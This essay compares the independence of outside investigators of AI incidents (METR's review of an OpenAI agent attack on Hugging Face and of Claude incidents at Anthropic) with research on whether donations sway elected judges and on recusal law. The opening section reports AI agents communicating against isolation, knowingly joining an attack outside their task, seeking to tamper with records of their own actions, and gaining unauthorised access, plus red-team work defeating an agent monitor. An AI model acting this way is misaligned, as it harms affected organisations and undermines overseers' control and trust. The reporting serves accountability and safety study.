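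Both concerns are mainly about access to future incidents, not fees. A bigger grant from a foundation would let METR hire more investigators, but it wouldn't get them into OpenAI's offices. Paying for the credits would not have helped much either. The pressure would largely disappear if OpenAI could not turn investigators away, just as an airline cannot turn away the government's investigators after a crash.

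This pressure can arise without any threat from OpenAI, because other developers can read the report and may decide from its tone whether to call METR after an accident of their own. An incident investigator is probably more exposed to it than an evaluator who tests every new model, because a developer may hope that nobody will find out about an accident. OpenAI could not keep its accident secret. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. If only the developer knew about an accident, it would have more to lose by inviting investigators, and so might need more reassurance that they would be kind.

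### Was the investigation independent?

One critic argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control over the investigators' report and that hardly any other industry would call such a report independent, yet OpenAI could take credit for having welcomed scrutiny. The same critic praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others complained that the team was too small and its questions too narrow, or that the investigators should have had access to the main model.

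OpenAI deserves some credit for voluntarily letting the investigators in. But they depended on the company because it could choose whether to give them access, so the complaint about their independence remains unanswered.

The extra visits are a better defence. OpenAI could have stopped after two days, with a report that relied on transcripts it had selected. Instead it supplied more than four times as many, during a busy period while its own inquiry was still going on. Wijk and colleagues believed the broader data greatly strengthened their report. This is some evidence that OpenAI wanted to know what had happened, or wanted the public to have a fuller account.

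The findings were also damaging to OpenAI, and an investigator who only wanted to please the company would not have published them. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and went ahead anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions.

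OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), found OpenAI's report disappointing and METR's far more revealing, so the outsiders evidently added something. But Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had reflected so little on its decisions and its safety culture, and METR's report could not fill that gap because those subjects were out of scope. METR's report is therefore good evidence that dependent investigators will say alarming things about a developer's models, but much weaker evidence that they would say equally alarming things about the people in charge.

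OpenAI does not seem to have punished METR for the report. METR's *Updates* for October describe how one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI agreed to host a METR team. So in the renewal model, the chance of renewal after a bad report was clearly above zero. It may have been lower for a report that blamed OpenAI's managers, but the investigators never had the opportunity to write one.

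*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests, as a partial remedy, that investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible and explain their methods. Outsiders could then judge the investigators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. In the model, publication raises the chance that somebody catches an omission. Cotra thinks that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as the people who wrote it.

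That may be right about the evidence in the report, but readers see only a small part of the material, and there was so much of it that even the investigators needed Sol's help to read it. Readers can easily question the report's inferences, but they would struggle to tell if a more damning transcript had been left out.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks closer to what METR proposed in July. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and announced that METR would investigate them independently. The agreement lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

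The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

Preparing evidence for an outside inquiry seems to have already improved Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed that the search had missed some relevant ones, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have discovered the gap anyway.

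Anthropic also withdrew part of its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought Claude had leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic said it had rushed the first analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. Its own staff made the correction, but the mistake had made its models look better than they were, which is a good reason to have someone else check the revised account.

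In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it would release a report as thorough as OpenAI's, with METR's findings in full, and by what date. They also asked whether it would hold comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed that giving an evaluator good access does not guarantee full publication.

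METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Anthropic incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Updates* list includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October and November but nothing on the incidents. However, the list is incomplete and also omits the Hugging Face report. If the eight weeks began soon after Anthropic's announcement, they ended in early November. METR may have needed longer, or it may have finished and still be discussing redactions with Anthropic.

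## Do elected judges favour their campaign donors?

AI assessors have published too few reports for anyone to measure how much financial dependence changes their conclusions. American state judges have a far longer record. They vote on thousands of cases, their campaigns must report who gave them money, and some serve a lame-duck term, after which the law bars them from running again. Elected judges tend to rule for the interests that funded them. At least some of this tendency seems to be bias caused by needing money for the next campaign, but estimates of that share range from about 15 per cent to two-thirds.

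### How judges raise money

As Shepherd and Kang explain in *Free to Judge* (2023), state judges make up 94 per cent of all American judges, and almost all of them face elections to win or keep their jobs. The ballot shows each candidate's party in partisan elections but not in nonpartisan ones. In a retention election, the judge has no opponent and voters decide only whether the judge stays. Judges rarely raise much for retention elections, but a contested seat on a state's supreme court can be expensive. In 2015–16, spending reached $1 million in each of 27 supreme court races.

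Much of the money comes from people who may have cases before the court. Lawyers gave 29 per cent of donations to high court candidates between 2000 and 2009, according to a figure cited in *Does Public Financing Affect Judicial Behavior?* by Hazelton, Montgomery and Nyhan. Business groups are also major donors. They paid for more than 90 per cent of the television advertising by outside groups in the same period, according to Shepherd's *Justice at Risk*.

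These advertisements can put pressure on a judge who takes no money from the groups behind them. ACS's *Skewed Justice* found that the more advertisements ran in a state's supreme court races, the less often its justices voted for criminal defendants. Groups that want to remove a judge for reasons unrelated to crime often call the judge soft on crime, because that charge sways voters. Studies that count only donations to the judge's own campaign do not measure this pressure.

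In surveys reported by Shepherd and Kang, almost half of judges said campaign contributions had at least "a little influence" on their decisions. More than half thought judges should not hear a case when one side has given to their campaign.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A researcher who sees only donations and votes can't tell whether the donations changed the votes or went to judges who already sided with the donors. Suppose that business groups give only to judges who would side with a business in 60 per cent of cases anyway, and give nothing to judges who would do so in 45 per cent. Selection alone will then make the judges with business donors vote for businesses 15 percentage points more often, even if the donations influence none of them. The same gap would appear if every judge started at 45 per cent and those with business donors moved up to 60 to keep them.

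Both effects can also occur together. A business group may back a judge who already favours it, and the judge may then favour it slightly more to keep its support.

Early national studies found that campaign donations correlate with judges' votes. Shepherd (2009), in *Money, Politics, and Impartial Justice*, analysed nearly all state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that donations from business, labour, doctors, insurers and lawyers were each associated with more votes for the litigants those groups favoured. Kang and Shepherd (2011), in *The Partisan Price of Justice*, studied business donations using every state supreme court case over four years. They found a statistically significant link between donations and decisions for judges who ran in partisan elections, but not for those who ran in nonpartisan ones, and concluded that political parties help connect donations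 to decisions.

*Justice at Risk* repeated the analysis with newer data, using 2,345 opinions in business cases from 2010 to 2012 and more than 175,000 donation records. Shepherd estimated that a justice who got 1 per cent of campaign funds from business would vote for the business side about 46 per cent of the time. The estimate rose to about 62 per cent for a justice who got a quarter of campaign funds from business, and to about 65 per cent for one who got half.

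Most of that increase comes at low levels of business funding. Going from 1 to 10 per cent raises the predicted figure by almost 12 points, whereas going from 50 to 100 per cent adds only about 3. The increase flattens partly because the model uses the logarithm of the business share. Some flattening still makes sense under either explanation, since a judge who already gets half of all donations from business probably has few pro-business votes left to add.

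Shepherd adjusted for the justice's party, the state's politics, its existing liability law and the apparent strength of each case. But party is a crude measure of a judge's views. Some Democrats are friendlier to business than others, and business donors have good reason to find out which. The link between business donations and votes for business was stronger among Democratic justices than among Republicans. Shepherd suggests that Republicans already voted for business so often that extra money changed little. The same pattern would appear if donors were good at identifying business-friendly Democrats.

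Unlike the 2011 paper, *Justice at Risk* found a link in both partisan and nonpartisan elections. It found none in retention elections, but those judges received so little business money that a modest link would have been hard to detect.

### Judges who cannot run again

To separate bias from selection, researchers need judges who won office in the usual way but have no future campaign to fund. Thirty-two states have mandatory retirement laws that bar people above a certain age, usually around seventy, from running for another term on the state supreme court. A justice who will pass that age during a term knows from the start that it is their last. Donors chose to support these justices just as they chose the others, so any selection effect should remain, but these justices no longer need to please donors before another election.

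Kang and Shepherd's *Free to Judge* uses three years of data from all fifty states to compare lame-duck justices with elected justices who could still run. The link between donations and votes was half to two-thirds weaker among the lame ducks. If the two groups were otherwise alike, bias would explain most of the link.

Lame-duck justices differ from other justices in ways that have nothing to do with the election calendar. They are older, for example, and a justice of 69 may care less than one of 50 about what donors think. The researchers adjusted for age and much else, but they also wanted to compare justices with their own earlier selves.

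In *Free to Judge Revisited*, Kang and Shepherd studied 31 justices in eight states who reached the retirement age in office between 2000 and 2023. They collected up to forty business cases a year from each justice's last two terms. They counted a vote as pro-business if it left the business better off in any way, for instance by reducing damages. The main analysis covers 5,783 votes.

In the second-to-last term, each additional percentage point of business money was associated with a 0.53-point higher chance of a pro-business vote. In the last term the figure was 0.45, about 15 per cent lower, and it stayed near that level throughout the term.

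A justice who can be re-elected and decides 100 business cases in a term would be expected to cast about 5.4 more pro-business votes if business had supplied 41 per cent of the campaign's money instead of 31. For a lame duck, the increase would be about 4.6 votes, so losing the prospect of re-election reduces the effect by less than one vote. The reduction is larger when a justice with average business funding is compared with one who had none, but it is still only two or three votes.

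Kang and Shepherd present the new study as further confirmation of the book, and say that the influence of money "shrinks dramatically" without re-election. The study does confirm the direction of the effect, but the two results differ greatly on its size. If 15 per cent is right, the book overstated the biasing effect by a factor of three or four.

### Why the estimates differ

One likely reason is that the later study compares lame ducks with justices who were also near the end of their careers. In their second-to-last term, the 31 justices could win at most one more election, whereas many justices in the book's comparison group could win several. In the renewal model, the value of future support, *V*, is lower with one term left to gain than with three, so the 31 justices probably already had less reason to please donors. Removing the chance of another election would then change their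 behaviour less than a comparison with younger colleagues would suggest.

Differences between judges could also have inflated the book's estimate. Today's lame ducks mostly began their careers when judicial campaigns were cheaper, and may have formed their habits before donors mattered so much. The gap may also reflect differences in place and time, since the book covers all fifty states over three years, whereas the 31 justices come from eight states over more than two decades, and half of those states held nonpartisan elections. With so few justices, some of the gap may be due to chance.

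Much of the other 85 per cent is probably selection, because donors know a good deal about the candidates they support. But a lame duck may also go on favouring donors for reasons that are closer to bias. After eight years of reading the law in a way that suited business, a justice may sincerely believe in that reading, or may not want to contradict earlier opinions. A justice may also still feel grateful to donors after the last election, or hope for a job at a law firm after retirement.

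Donors' behaviour may also hide part of any fall in bias during a justice's last term. Kang and Shepherd measure the business share in each justice's most recent election, so the last-term figure comes from a campaign in which donors could see that the winner would never run again. Donors who give to gain influence have less reason to give to that campaign. More of the remaining money should therefore come from people who simply like the justice's views, and it would predict the justice's votes better even if it influenced them less.

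### How firm is a result from 31 judges?

The 5,783 votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would, because votes by the same justice resemble one another. Kang and Shepherd adjust for this, but 31 justices is still a small sample, and a few with unusual careers could shift the result.

They report that the difference between the two terms is statistically significant but give no p-value or margin of error for it. The standard error of each estimate is about as large as the gap between them, so the true fall could be a good deal smaller or larger than 15 per cent. The difference could still be significant, because the same justices produced both figures and some of the errors should cancel out.

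The model also has two problems. It gives each state and each year its own baseline, but the description includes none for each justice, so the model still partly compares justices with one another. The published results also list no separate adjustment for being in a last term. If justices became slightly less friendly to business in their final years, whoever had funded them, this could appear in the model as a weaker effect of money. A general drop of two or three points in pro-business voting would be about enough to produce the reported change. The year baselines should absorb some of this drop, but not a change that comes with age.

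In the study's favour, the result held under several changes in method, such as dropping most of the adjustments. The coding of votes also probably understates the effect of money. Many business cases matter only to the company involved, not to donors. Including them adds noise, so the link may be stronger in the cases donors care about.

Rebe's *Analyzing the Link between Dollars and Decisions* describes two older studies with similar findings on timing. One, of injury cases in Alabama, Kentucky and Ohio, found no sign of donor influence just after an election, but judges' decisions moved closer to donors' preferences as the next election approached. The other, Shepherd's 2009 paper, also compared retiring judges with other judges and found that the retiring judges behaved differently.

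Rebe's own study tested whether judges in danger of losing their seats pay more attention to donors, using 400 cases from 16 states and donations from the lawyers in each case. Among judges who had won their last election with less than 63 per cent of the vote, the predicted chance of a vote for the appellant was 26 per cent if the other side's lawyers had given $10,000 more, and 82 per cent if the appellant's lawyers had. Among judges with safer seats, the chance rose less, from 42 to 67 per cent. This is consistent with judges worrying about re-election, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

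### Donations from lawyers

Lawyers are useful donors to study because researchers can match their gifts to particular cases. In Rebe's sample, judges voted for the appellant 67 per cent of the time when the appellant's lawyers had given them more than the other side's lawyers had, and 44 per cent when they had given less. Selection could still explain some of this gap, since lawyers give to judges whose views they share.

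The political scientist Damon Cann tried to separate the effect of donations in Georgia from the effect of views that lawyers and judges share. He used an instrumental variable, which affects how much a lawyer donates but has no other influence on the ruling. A researcher can then use only the differences in donations that the instrument accounts for, and ignore those that come from shared views. Cann found that donations increased judges' support for the lawyers who gave them.

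One of Cann's instruments was whether a public defender, a lawyer employed by the state to represent poor defendants, argued the case. Hazelton and colleagues object that rulings in these cases can differ for reasons unrelated to donations. Public defenders' clients often get a weaker defence, and are more likely to belong to racial minorities, whom some judges may treat worse. If so, the method would attribute differences to donations that have other causes.

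Cann, Chris Bonneau and Brent Boyea later compared judges with similar ideologies, only some of whom had received money from a lawyer in the case. According to Rebe, they found a strong link in Michigan but none in Texas or Nevada. An earlier study by Cann had found none in Wisconsin. Nobody seems to know why Michigan and Georgia differ from the rest. Matching on ideology also can't rule out that a lawyer and a judge are friends, or agree about the lawyer's particular area of law.

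### Public money in North Carolina

If private donations bias judges, replacing them with public money should reduce the bias. North Carolina passed a law in 2002 that let judicial candidates run on public funds, starting with the 2004 elections. To qualify, candidates had to collect donations of no more than $500 each and accept spending limits. A qualifying supreme court candidate in a contested race received about $200,000. The legislature ended the scheme in 2013.

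Hazelton and colleagues studied the six supreme court justices who served both before and after the reform, two of whom took public money. They examined 492 votes in 125 cases on which the court had split. They counted a lawyer as a justice's donor if the lawyer had made gifts of at least $100 to that justice in the previous eight years. The table shows how often the justices voted for the plaintiff, or for the prosecution in criminal cases.

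| Whose lawyer had donated | Publicly funded justices, before reform | Publicly funded justices, after reform | Other justices, before reform | Other justices, after reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's | 80% | 20% | 43% | 33% |
| Neither side's | 48% | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| Defendant's | 0% | 17% | 100% | 40% |

Before the reform, the two justices who later took public money backed the plaintiff 32 percentage points more often when the plaintiff's lawyer was a donor than when neither side's lawyer was. After the reform, they backed the plaintiff 31 points less often in the first kind of case than in the second, a drop of 63 points. The same measure fell by 13 points for the other four justices, which suggests that something besides public funding was changing. Subtracting their drop leaves 50 points that public funding might explain. The full model, which also uses donations from defendants'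 lawyers and adjusts for the type of case, gives about 60 points.

The subtractions remove lasting differences between justices, such as one always being more conservative than another, and shifts that affect the whole court. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed their treatment of donors in the same way without the reform, which is hard to check with six people.

An effect of 60 points is also too large to be very believable. The figures of 80 and 0 per cent in the first column of results come from only eight cases. Before the reform, the justices who never took public money seem to have voted against their donors, siding with the plaintiff every time the defendant's lawyer had given them money. The publicly funded justices did something similar after the reform. If public money had only removed a bias, their support for plaintiffs with donor lawyers should have fallen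 from 80 per cent to about 51, but it fell to 20. Judges have no obvious reason to punish their own donors, so chance probably explains much of this pattern.

When Hazelton and colleagues accounted for all the votes coming from six justices, the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They describe their findings as "not definitive".

Even with the reform, the two participants received about $180,000 from lawyers between 2003 and 2009, or $90,000 each. The other four received over $480,000, or about $120,000 each. The gifts to the participants were typically smaller, so no single donor mattered as much, but this alone probably didn't transform how they voted.

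### Judges who give work to their donors

The best evidence that donations change what judges do comes from Texas trial courts, and it concerns which lawyers get paid work rather than who wins cases. Many Texas counties pay private lawyers to represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. In Harris County, which includes Houston, judges are supposed to assign these cases by rotating through a list of lawyers.

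Sukhatme and Jenkins (2021), in *Pay to Play?*, matched 290,633 felony cases in Harris County with lawyers' donations to the judges who assigned them. Lawyers who had donated to a judge received about 53 cases from that judge on average, compared with 24 for lawyers who hadn't. The average donation was $338, and each dollar donated was associated with about $28 in fees. In an extreme example, one lawyer gave a judge $9,000 over a decade and received at least 1,974 cases.

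Greater skill doesn't seem to explain why judges gave donors more work. Sukhatme and Jenkins found that the same lawyers got more work from judges they had donated to than from other judges. Donors also got no better results for their clients than other lawyers did, and possibly worse ones, perhaps because they had taken on too many cases.

Friendship could also explain why donors get more cases. Lawyers may donate to the judges who like them best, and those judges might have assigned them the work anyway. Yáñez and Sukhatme therefore examined the timing of donations in *Judges for Sale* (2023). Donors received twice as many cases as other lawyers in the month they donated. They estimate that nearly two-thirds of the increase was due to the donation itself and the rest to shared preferences, such as personal or political ties. A version of the paper that Sukhatme presented at the University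 of Houston Law Center in 2026 covers more than 800,000 case assignments.

In 2015 Travis County, which includes Austin, stopped judges from overriding the random rotation that assigned lawyers to cases. In *Does discretion by elected judges benefit defendants, or judges?*, Oh (2025) compared lawyers who had gained most from the judges' discretion with those who had gained less. Once donations could no longer bring in extra cases, the average lawyer became 21 per cent less likely to donate. Some lawyers had evidently donated in the hope of getting work, but the size of the fall suggests that most donations had other motives, or that lawyers still wanted the judges' goodwill.

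Defendants also benefited when judges lost their discretion over which lawyers to choose. Conviction rates fell by 9 to 13 per cent. Oh found signs that the lawyers judges had favoured were less effective than the others, although judges had defended their discretion by saying they knew which lawyers were good.

Favouring a donor is easier in these assignments than in a supreme court ruling, because the judge doesn't have to write an opinion or persuade colleagues, and no opposing party has a reason to appeal. The Texas results therefore show that quite small gifts can affect a public official's choices when nobody is checking them, but not that judges bend the law for donors to the same degree.

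### The sceptics' case

Sceptics such as Bonneau argue that nobody has shown that donations lead to favourable rulings, because donors may be rewarding judges for past votes or keeping friendly ones in office. This objection is strong against the national correlations but less convincing against the lame-duck studies, because a judge's views should not change when re-election becomes impossible. Still, the cleanest of these comparisons found a small effect in a small sample.

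They can also point out that Kang and Shepherd's 2011 study found a link only in partisan elections, whereas Rebe's estimates were larger for nonpartisan ones. The studies looked at different donors in different years, which may explain some of the disagreement. But neither settles whether the type of election matters. Rebe's difference was not statistically significant, and finding a significant link in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The disagreement is a stronger reason to distrust claims about which elections are worst than to doubt that donations matter at all.

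A dispute in Louisiana showed how easily such research can go wrong. In 2008 Vernon Palmer and John Levendis published a study that used correlations between donations and rulings to question how the state's supreme court justices voted. Other scholars attacked its methods, and the dean of Tulane University's law school wrote to the court to apologise. A judge accused on such evidence has good reason to complain, because a pattern across many cases can't show that money decided any one of them.

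The researchers have interests too. The American Constitution Society, a progressive lawyers' organisation, sponsored *Justice at Risk*, and much of the national evidence comes from Shepherd and Kang, who want to change how states choose judges. This raises the usual worry that a funder will pick researchers who already lean its way. Outsiders have some protection here because court opinions and donation records are public, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the count.

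Even a small effect from donations can matter. Kang and Shepherd estimate that a $10,000 gift from a business raises the odds of a pro-business vote by only about 1 per cent, but campaigns often raise many times that amount. They acknowledge that law, party and judicial philosophy also matter, and that in many cases all the judges vote the same way whatever their donors want. The effect is likely to be concentrated in close cases, where a single vote on a supreme court can settle the law for the whole state.

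Kang and Shepherd propose giving each justice one long term with no chance of re-election. Justices would no longer need to please donors before the next campaign, but one who left the bench at sixty would need another job and might rule with future employers in mind. Donors could also still help choose who becomes a justice, which may matter more than re-election if the 15 per cent estimate is roughly right.

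## Do recusal and disclosure rules correct the bias?

A single long term would free judges from worrying about the next campaign. American law mostly relies on a more modest remedy, recusal, in which a judge with a conflict of interest withdraws from the case and nothing else changes. Courts are strict about judges whose pay or budget depends on a verdict but much more lenient about campaign donors. Nobody seems to have shown that stricter recusal rules change case outcomes.

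### Judges who live on fines

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned the mayor of an Ohio village, who tried people accused of possessing alcohol during Prohibition. He sat without a jury and collected about $12 in court costs from each defendant he convicted, but nothing from those he acquitted. These payments had brought him $696.35 on top of his salary.

The Court overturned the conviction without asking whether the money had swayed this mayor. It accepted that some mayors would ignore $12, but held that due process, the constitutional right to fair legal proceedings, forbids any procedure that offers a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to treat the accused unfairly.

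The fines in *Tumey* also helped fund the village, which gave the mayor a second reason to convict. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that this reason was enough by itself to disqualify a mayor from judging a case. The mayor in that case earned nothing from convictions, but he was responsible for the town's finances, and the town relied on fines from his court.

In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this principle by upholding a conviction by a mayor whose salary did not depend on the verdict and who had little to do with the city's financial policy. The renewal model leads to the same result because his pay was the same either way.

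In *Caliste v. Cantrell*, the Fifth Circuit applied *Ward* to a modern court. Harry Cantrell, a magistrate judge in New Orleans, required about half of the arrestees who came before him to post a secured money bond. One of them, Adrian Caliste, needed more than two weeks to raise the roughly $600 that a $5,000 bond would have cost him. Part of what defendants paid for such bonds went into a fund for the judges' staff, supplies and travel. The fund had recently spent more than $250,000 per judge. Bond fees supplied 20 to 25 per cent of that, so each judge's operations depended on them for at least $50,000.

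Cantrell could not take this money home, but the court, as quoted by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, found that he had a "direct and personal interest" in the fund because he needed it to run his chambers. Days earlier, another panel of the Fifth Circuit (2019) had reached the same conclusion about the fines and fees that New Orleans judges imposed after convictions. Free computing credits help an AI evaluator much as the fund helped Cantrell, by paying for work it could not otherwise do.

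Recusal would have been useless in New Orleans because all 13 judges administered the fund, and any colleague who replaced Cantrell would have had the same conflict. The court's funding had to change instead, and WWNO, a local radio station, reported on a new state law meant to change it.

### A coal executive's candidate

The U.S. Supreme Court first applied these principles to campaign spending in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey, a coal company, to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies. Before the appeal reached the state's highest court, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer, Brent Benjamin, unseat one of that court's justices.

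Blankenship gave $1,000, the legal maximum, to Benjamin's own campaign committee and almost $2.5 million to a political group named And For The Sake Of The Kids. He spent the rest on letters and advertisements. He spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined and three times as much as Benjamin's committee. Benjamin won with 53.3 per cent of the vote.

Benjamin refused three times to withdraw from the case. The court twice threw out the $50 million award by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority both times. Two colleagues withdrew before the second vote, one because photographs had shown him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other apparently because he had publicly criticised Blankenship. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose their replacements.

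The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, found a serious risk of bias, though he did not find that Benjamin was actually biased or question his sincerity. Such a risk arises when someone with a personal stake in a case has a "significant and disproportionate influence" in putting the judge on the case while it is pending or imminent. A court applying this test compares the donor's spending with the total the campaign raised and the total spent on the election, and considers how much the spending seems to have affected the result.

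Kennedy compared Blankenship to a man who chooses the judge in his own case, a comparison that covers selection as well as bias. Even if Benjamin felt no gratitude and would always have voted for Massey, Caperton would still have had good reason to object that his opponent had picked one of the five people deciding the appeal.

Later in 2009, the West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin and threw out the award again. That result shows why a rule about the risk of bias is a poor guide to whether a particular decision was wrong, though it doesn't show that Benjamin was right to take part.

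### Forty questions

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, objected that courts could not apply Kennedy's test consistently, and listed forty questions it left open. He asked how much money is too much, whether money given to an outside group counts the same as money given to the candidate, and how long a judge's gratitude lasts. He also asked whether a judge must withdraw from every case involving a member of a trade association that paid for the campaign, and whether a judge must avoid cases involving people who spent heavily on the other side, because the judge might hold a grudge against them.

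Roberts thought even this case was less clear than it looked, because Benjamin had no control over Blankenship's spending beyond the first $1,000. He also predicted many hopeless recusal motions, since litigants often file claims with little chance of success and each would now argue that its case was the most extreme so far. Roberts feared that these accusations of bias would damage public confidence more than an occasional failure to recuse.

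The wave does not seem to have arrived. In *Judicial Recusal in Wisconsin and Beyond*, Clinger and Yablon (2023) found no other court decision in the following 14 years holding that campaign funding had violated due process. They add that litigants seldom ask for recusal on this ground because they know the test is hard to meet.

Roberts was therefore probably wrong about the volume of claims, but the record gives some support to his complaint about the test. Courts have avoided inconsistent answers to his questions largely by treating *Caperton* as unique. Only a $3 million donation is known to have met the standard, so it gives a judge little help in deciding whether a $50,000 donation is too much.

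### Fixed limits on donations

Kennedy expected states to deal with ordinary donations through stricter rules of their own. Under the American Bar Association's model code, for example, a judge must withdraw if a party or its lawyer has given the judge's campaign more than a set amount within a set number of years. The code leaves both numbers to each state. California set the amount at $1,500 for its trial judges, and Utah set it at $50. According to Clinger and Yablon, several states have fixed limits of this kind and several more have an objective standard without a dollar figure, but most leave the decision to the judge.

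A fixed limit answers the first of Roberts's questions and is easy to apply, but it is also easy to avoid if it covers only gifts to the candidate. Blankenship's direct donation was $1,000, which is below California's limit, and the other $3 million would not have counted.

A litigant could also use a fixed limit to get rid of an unfriendly judge. In a state with a $1,500 limit, a company that expects to lose before a particular judge could donate $1,501 and then demand that the judge withdraw. A state can prevent this by letting only the donor's opponent invoke the rule. Justice Antonin Scalia, who also dissented in *Caperton*, similarly worried about giving lawyers another way to treat litigation as a game.

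### Wisconsin's opposite rule

Wisconsin's main business lobby, Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce, spent about $2.2 million supporting Annette Ziegler's 2007 campaign for the state supreme court. Later that year, Ziegler heard a major tax case in which the lobby had filed a brief, and she wrote the opinion for a 4–3 majority that ruled as the lobby wanted. A month after the hearing, she withdrew from a case brought partly by the Wisconsin Realtors Association, which had given her campaign $8,625. Unlike the business lobby, the Realtors were a party to their case, but a judge is unlikely to feel more indebted for $8,625 than for $2.2 million.

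In 2010 the court voted 4–3 to adopt recusal rules that these two organisations had written. Under these rules, neither a lawful campaign contribution nor independent spending is ever enough by itself to require recusal, even if it comes from a party to the case. Ziegler voted with the majority, and no justice withdrew from the vote over support from the organisations.

The majority argued that automatic recusal would imply that any donation compromises a judge. It also relied on the small size of direct donations, which the law then capped at $1,000. In 2015 the legislature raised the cap to $20,000 for individuals and let political parties give unlimited amounts. In 2017, fifty-four retired judges asked the court to require its members to recuse themselves when a litigant or lawyer had provided more than $10,000 in support. The court refused by five votes to two.

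Wisconsin Watch (2025) puts spending on the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election at $114.2 million, a national record. The winner, Susan Crawford, had received about $11.7 million from the Democratic Party. A group of congressmen then asked her to withdraw from a case about the state's congressional districts, in which Democrats stood to gain seats.

Crawford refused to recuse herself in *Wis. Business Leaders for Democracy v. Wis. Elections Comm'n* (2025). She pointed out that the political party was not a litigant, that the case was filed after the election, and that the party's money was a small fraction of the total (about a tenth). Another liberal justice, Janet Protasiewicz, had given similar reasons in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Stephen Joseph Wright v. Wisconsin Elections Commission*, writing that withdrawing over donations from a non-litigant would be unprecedented.

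These are real differences from *Caperton*, but Crawford's last argument is weaker. She said the Democrats' money was offset by a roughly equal amount that Republicans gave her opponent. This may mean the Democrats did not decide the election, but it doesn't make the winner any less grateful to them.

A group of retired judges tried again in January 2026 with a petition that, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's summary, would make recusal mandatory where campaign support raised a reasonable concern about a judge's impartiality. The petition included no dollar amount. At a hearing in June, Justice Brian Hagedorn complained that it would leave judges with as much discretion as before. "A lot of this feels like PR cover to me," he said (Lehr, 2026, *Wisconsin Supreme Court weighs judicial recusal rules*).

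The state's trial lawyers objected that the petition's definition of support might include knocking on doors or posting on social media, and that a judge could not always tell whose money a political committee had spent. Hagedorn also pointed out that every justice had decided cases involving parties that had spent money for or against them. *Wisconsin Supreme Court to have committee study recusal rules* (Redman, 2026) quotes an example in which a union had spent almost $40,000 opposing Hagedorn and more than $400,000 supporting the chief justice, and both sat on its case.

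The court voted 5–2 to set up a study committee, which the petitioners wanted by then. Justice Rebecca Bradley voted against it, predicting that the liberal majority would never give up a system that had won it elections. The committee does not seem to have released a proposal by early December 2026.

Both sides have changed their positions on recusal as campaign funding has shifted. Conservatives wrote the 2010 rule when business groups were paying for their campaigns, and now complain about justices funded by the Democratic Party. Liberals dissented from that rule and now rely on it. A neutral recusal rule is hard to design when everyone voting on it knows which judges it would remove.

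### Who decides whether a judge is biased?

State supreme court justices rule on their own recusal in 35 states, according to a 2016 count cited by Wisconsin Watch. Wisconsin's court held in 2011 that the other justices cannot overrule a colleague who refuses to withdraw, and Justice Crawford wrote in her recusal order that she alone decides.

Justice Kennedy explained in *Caperton* why it is unsatisfactory to rely on judges to assess their own bias. Judges can search their consciences honestly and still misread their motives, and nobody else can check that search. The Court therefore asked what would tempt an average judge. But under rules like Wisconsin's, the judge who received the money still decides whether an average judge would have been tempted.

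In a Wisconsin case from 2015, a prosecutor was investigating whether a governor's campaign had illegally coordinated with outside groups. Some people and organisations under investigation had spent millions supporting two of the justices, David Prosser and Michael Gableman, so the prosecutor asked both to withdraw. They took part in the case for months without answering the request, then refused it on the day the court ended the investigation. Prosser explained his reasons two weeks later, but Gableman never did. Another justice, Ann Walsh Bradley, had withdrawn at the outset because her son worked with one of the lawyers.

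Since 2011, New York's court administrators have not assigned a case to a judge who recently received $2,500 or more from one of its lawyers or parties, so no one has to ask those judges to step aside. The rule doesn't cover smaller or indirect donations, but where it applies, lawyers don't have to accuse a judge of bias and then argue the rest of the case in front of the same judge.

### Do recusal rules change anything?

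Judges rarely recuse themselves because of a campaign donor. Clinger and Yablon reviewed about fifteen years of recusal disputes in Wisconsin and found that the justice stayed on the case in nearly every one. There does not seem to be a national count, and one would be hard to produce because judges often withdraw without giving a reason.

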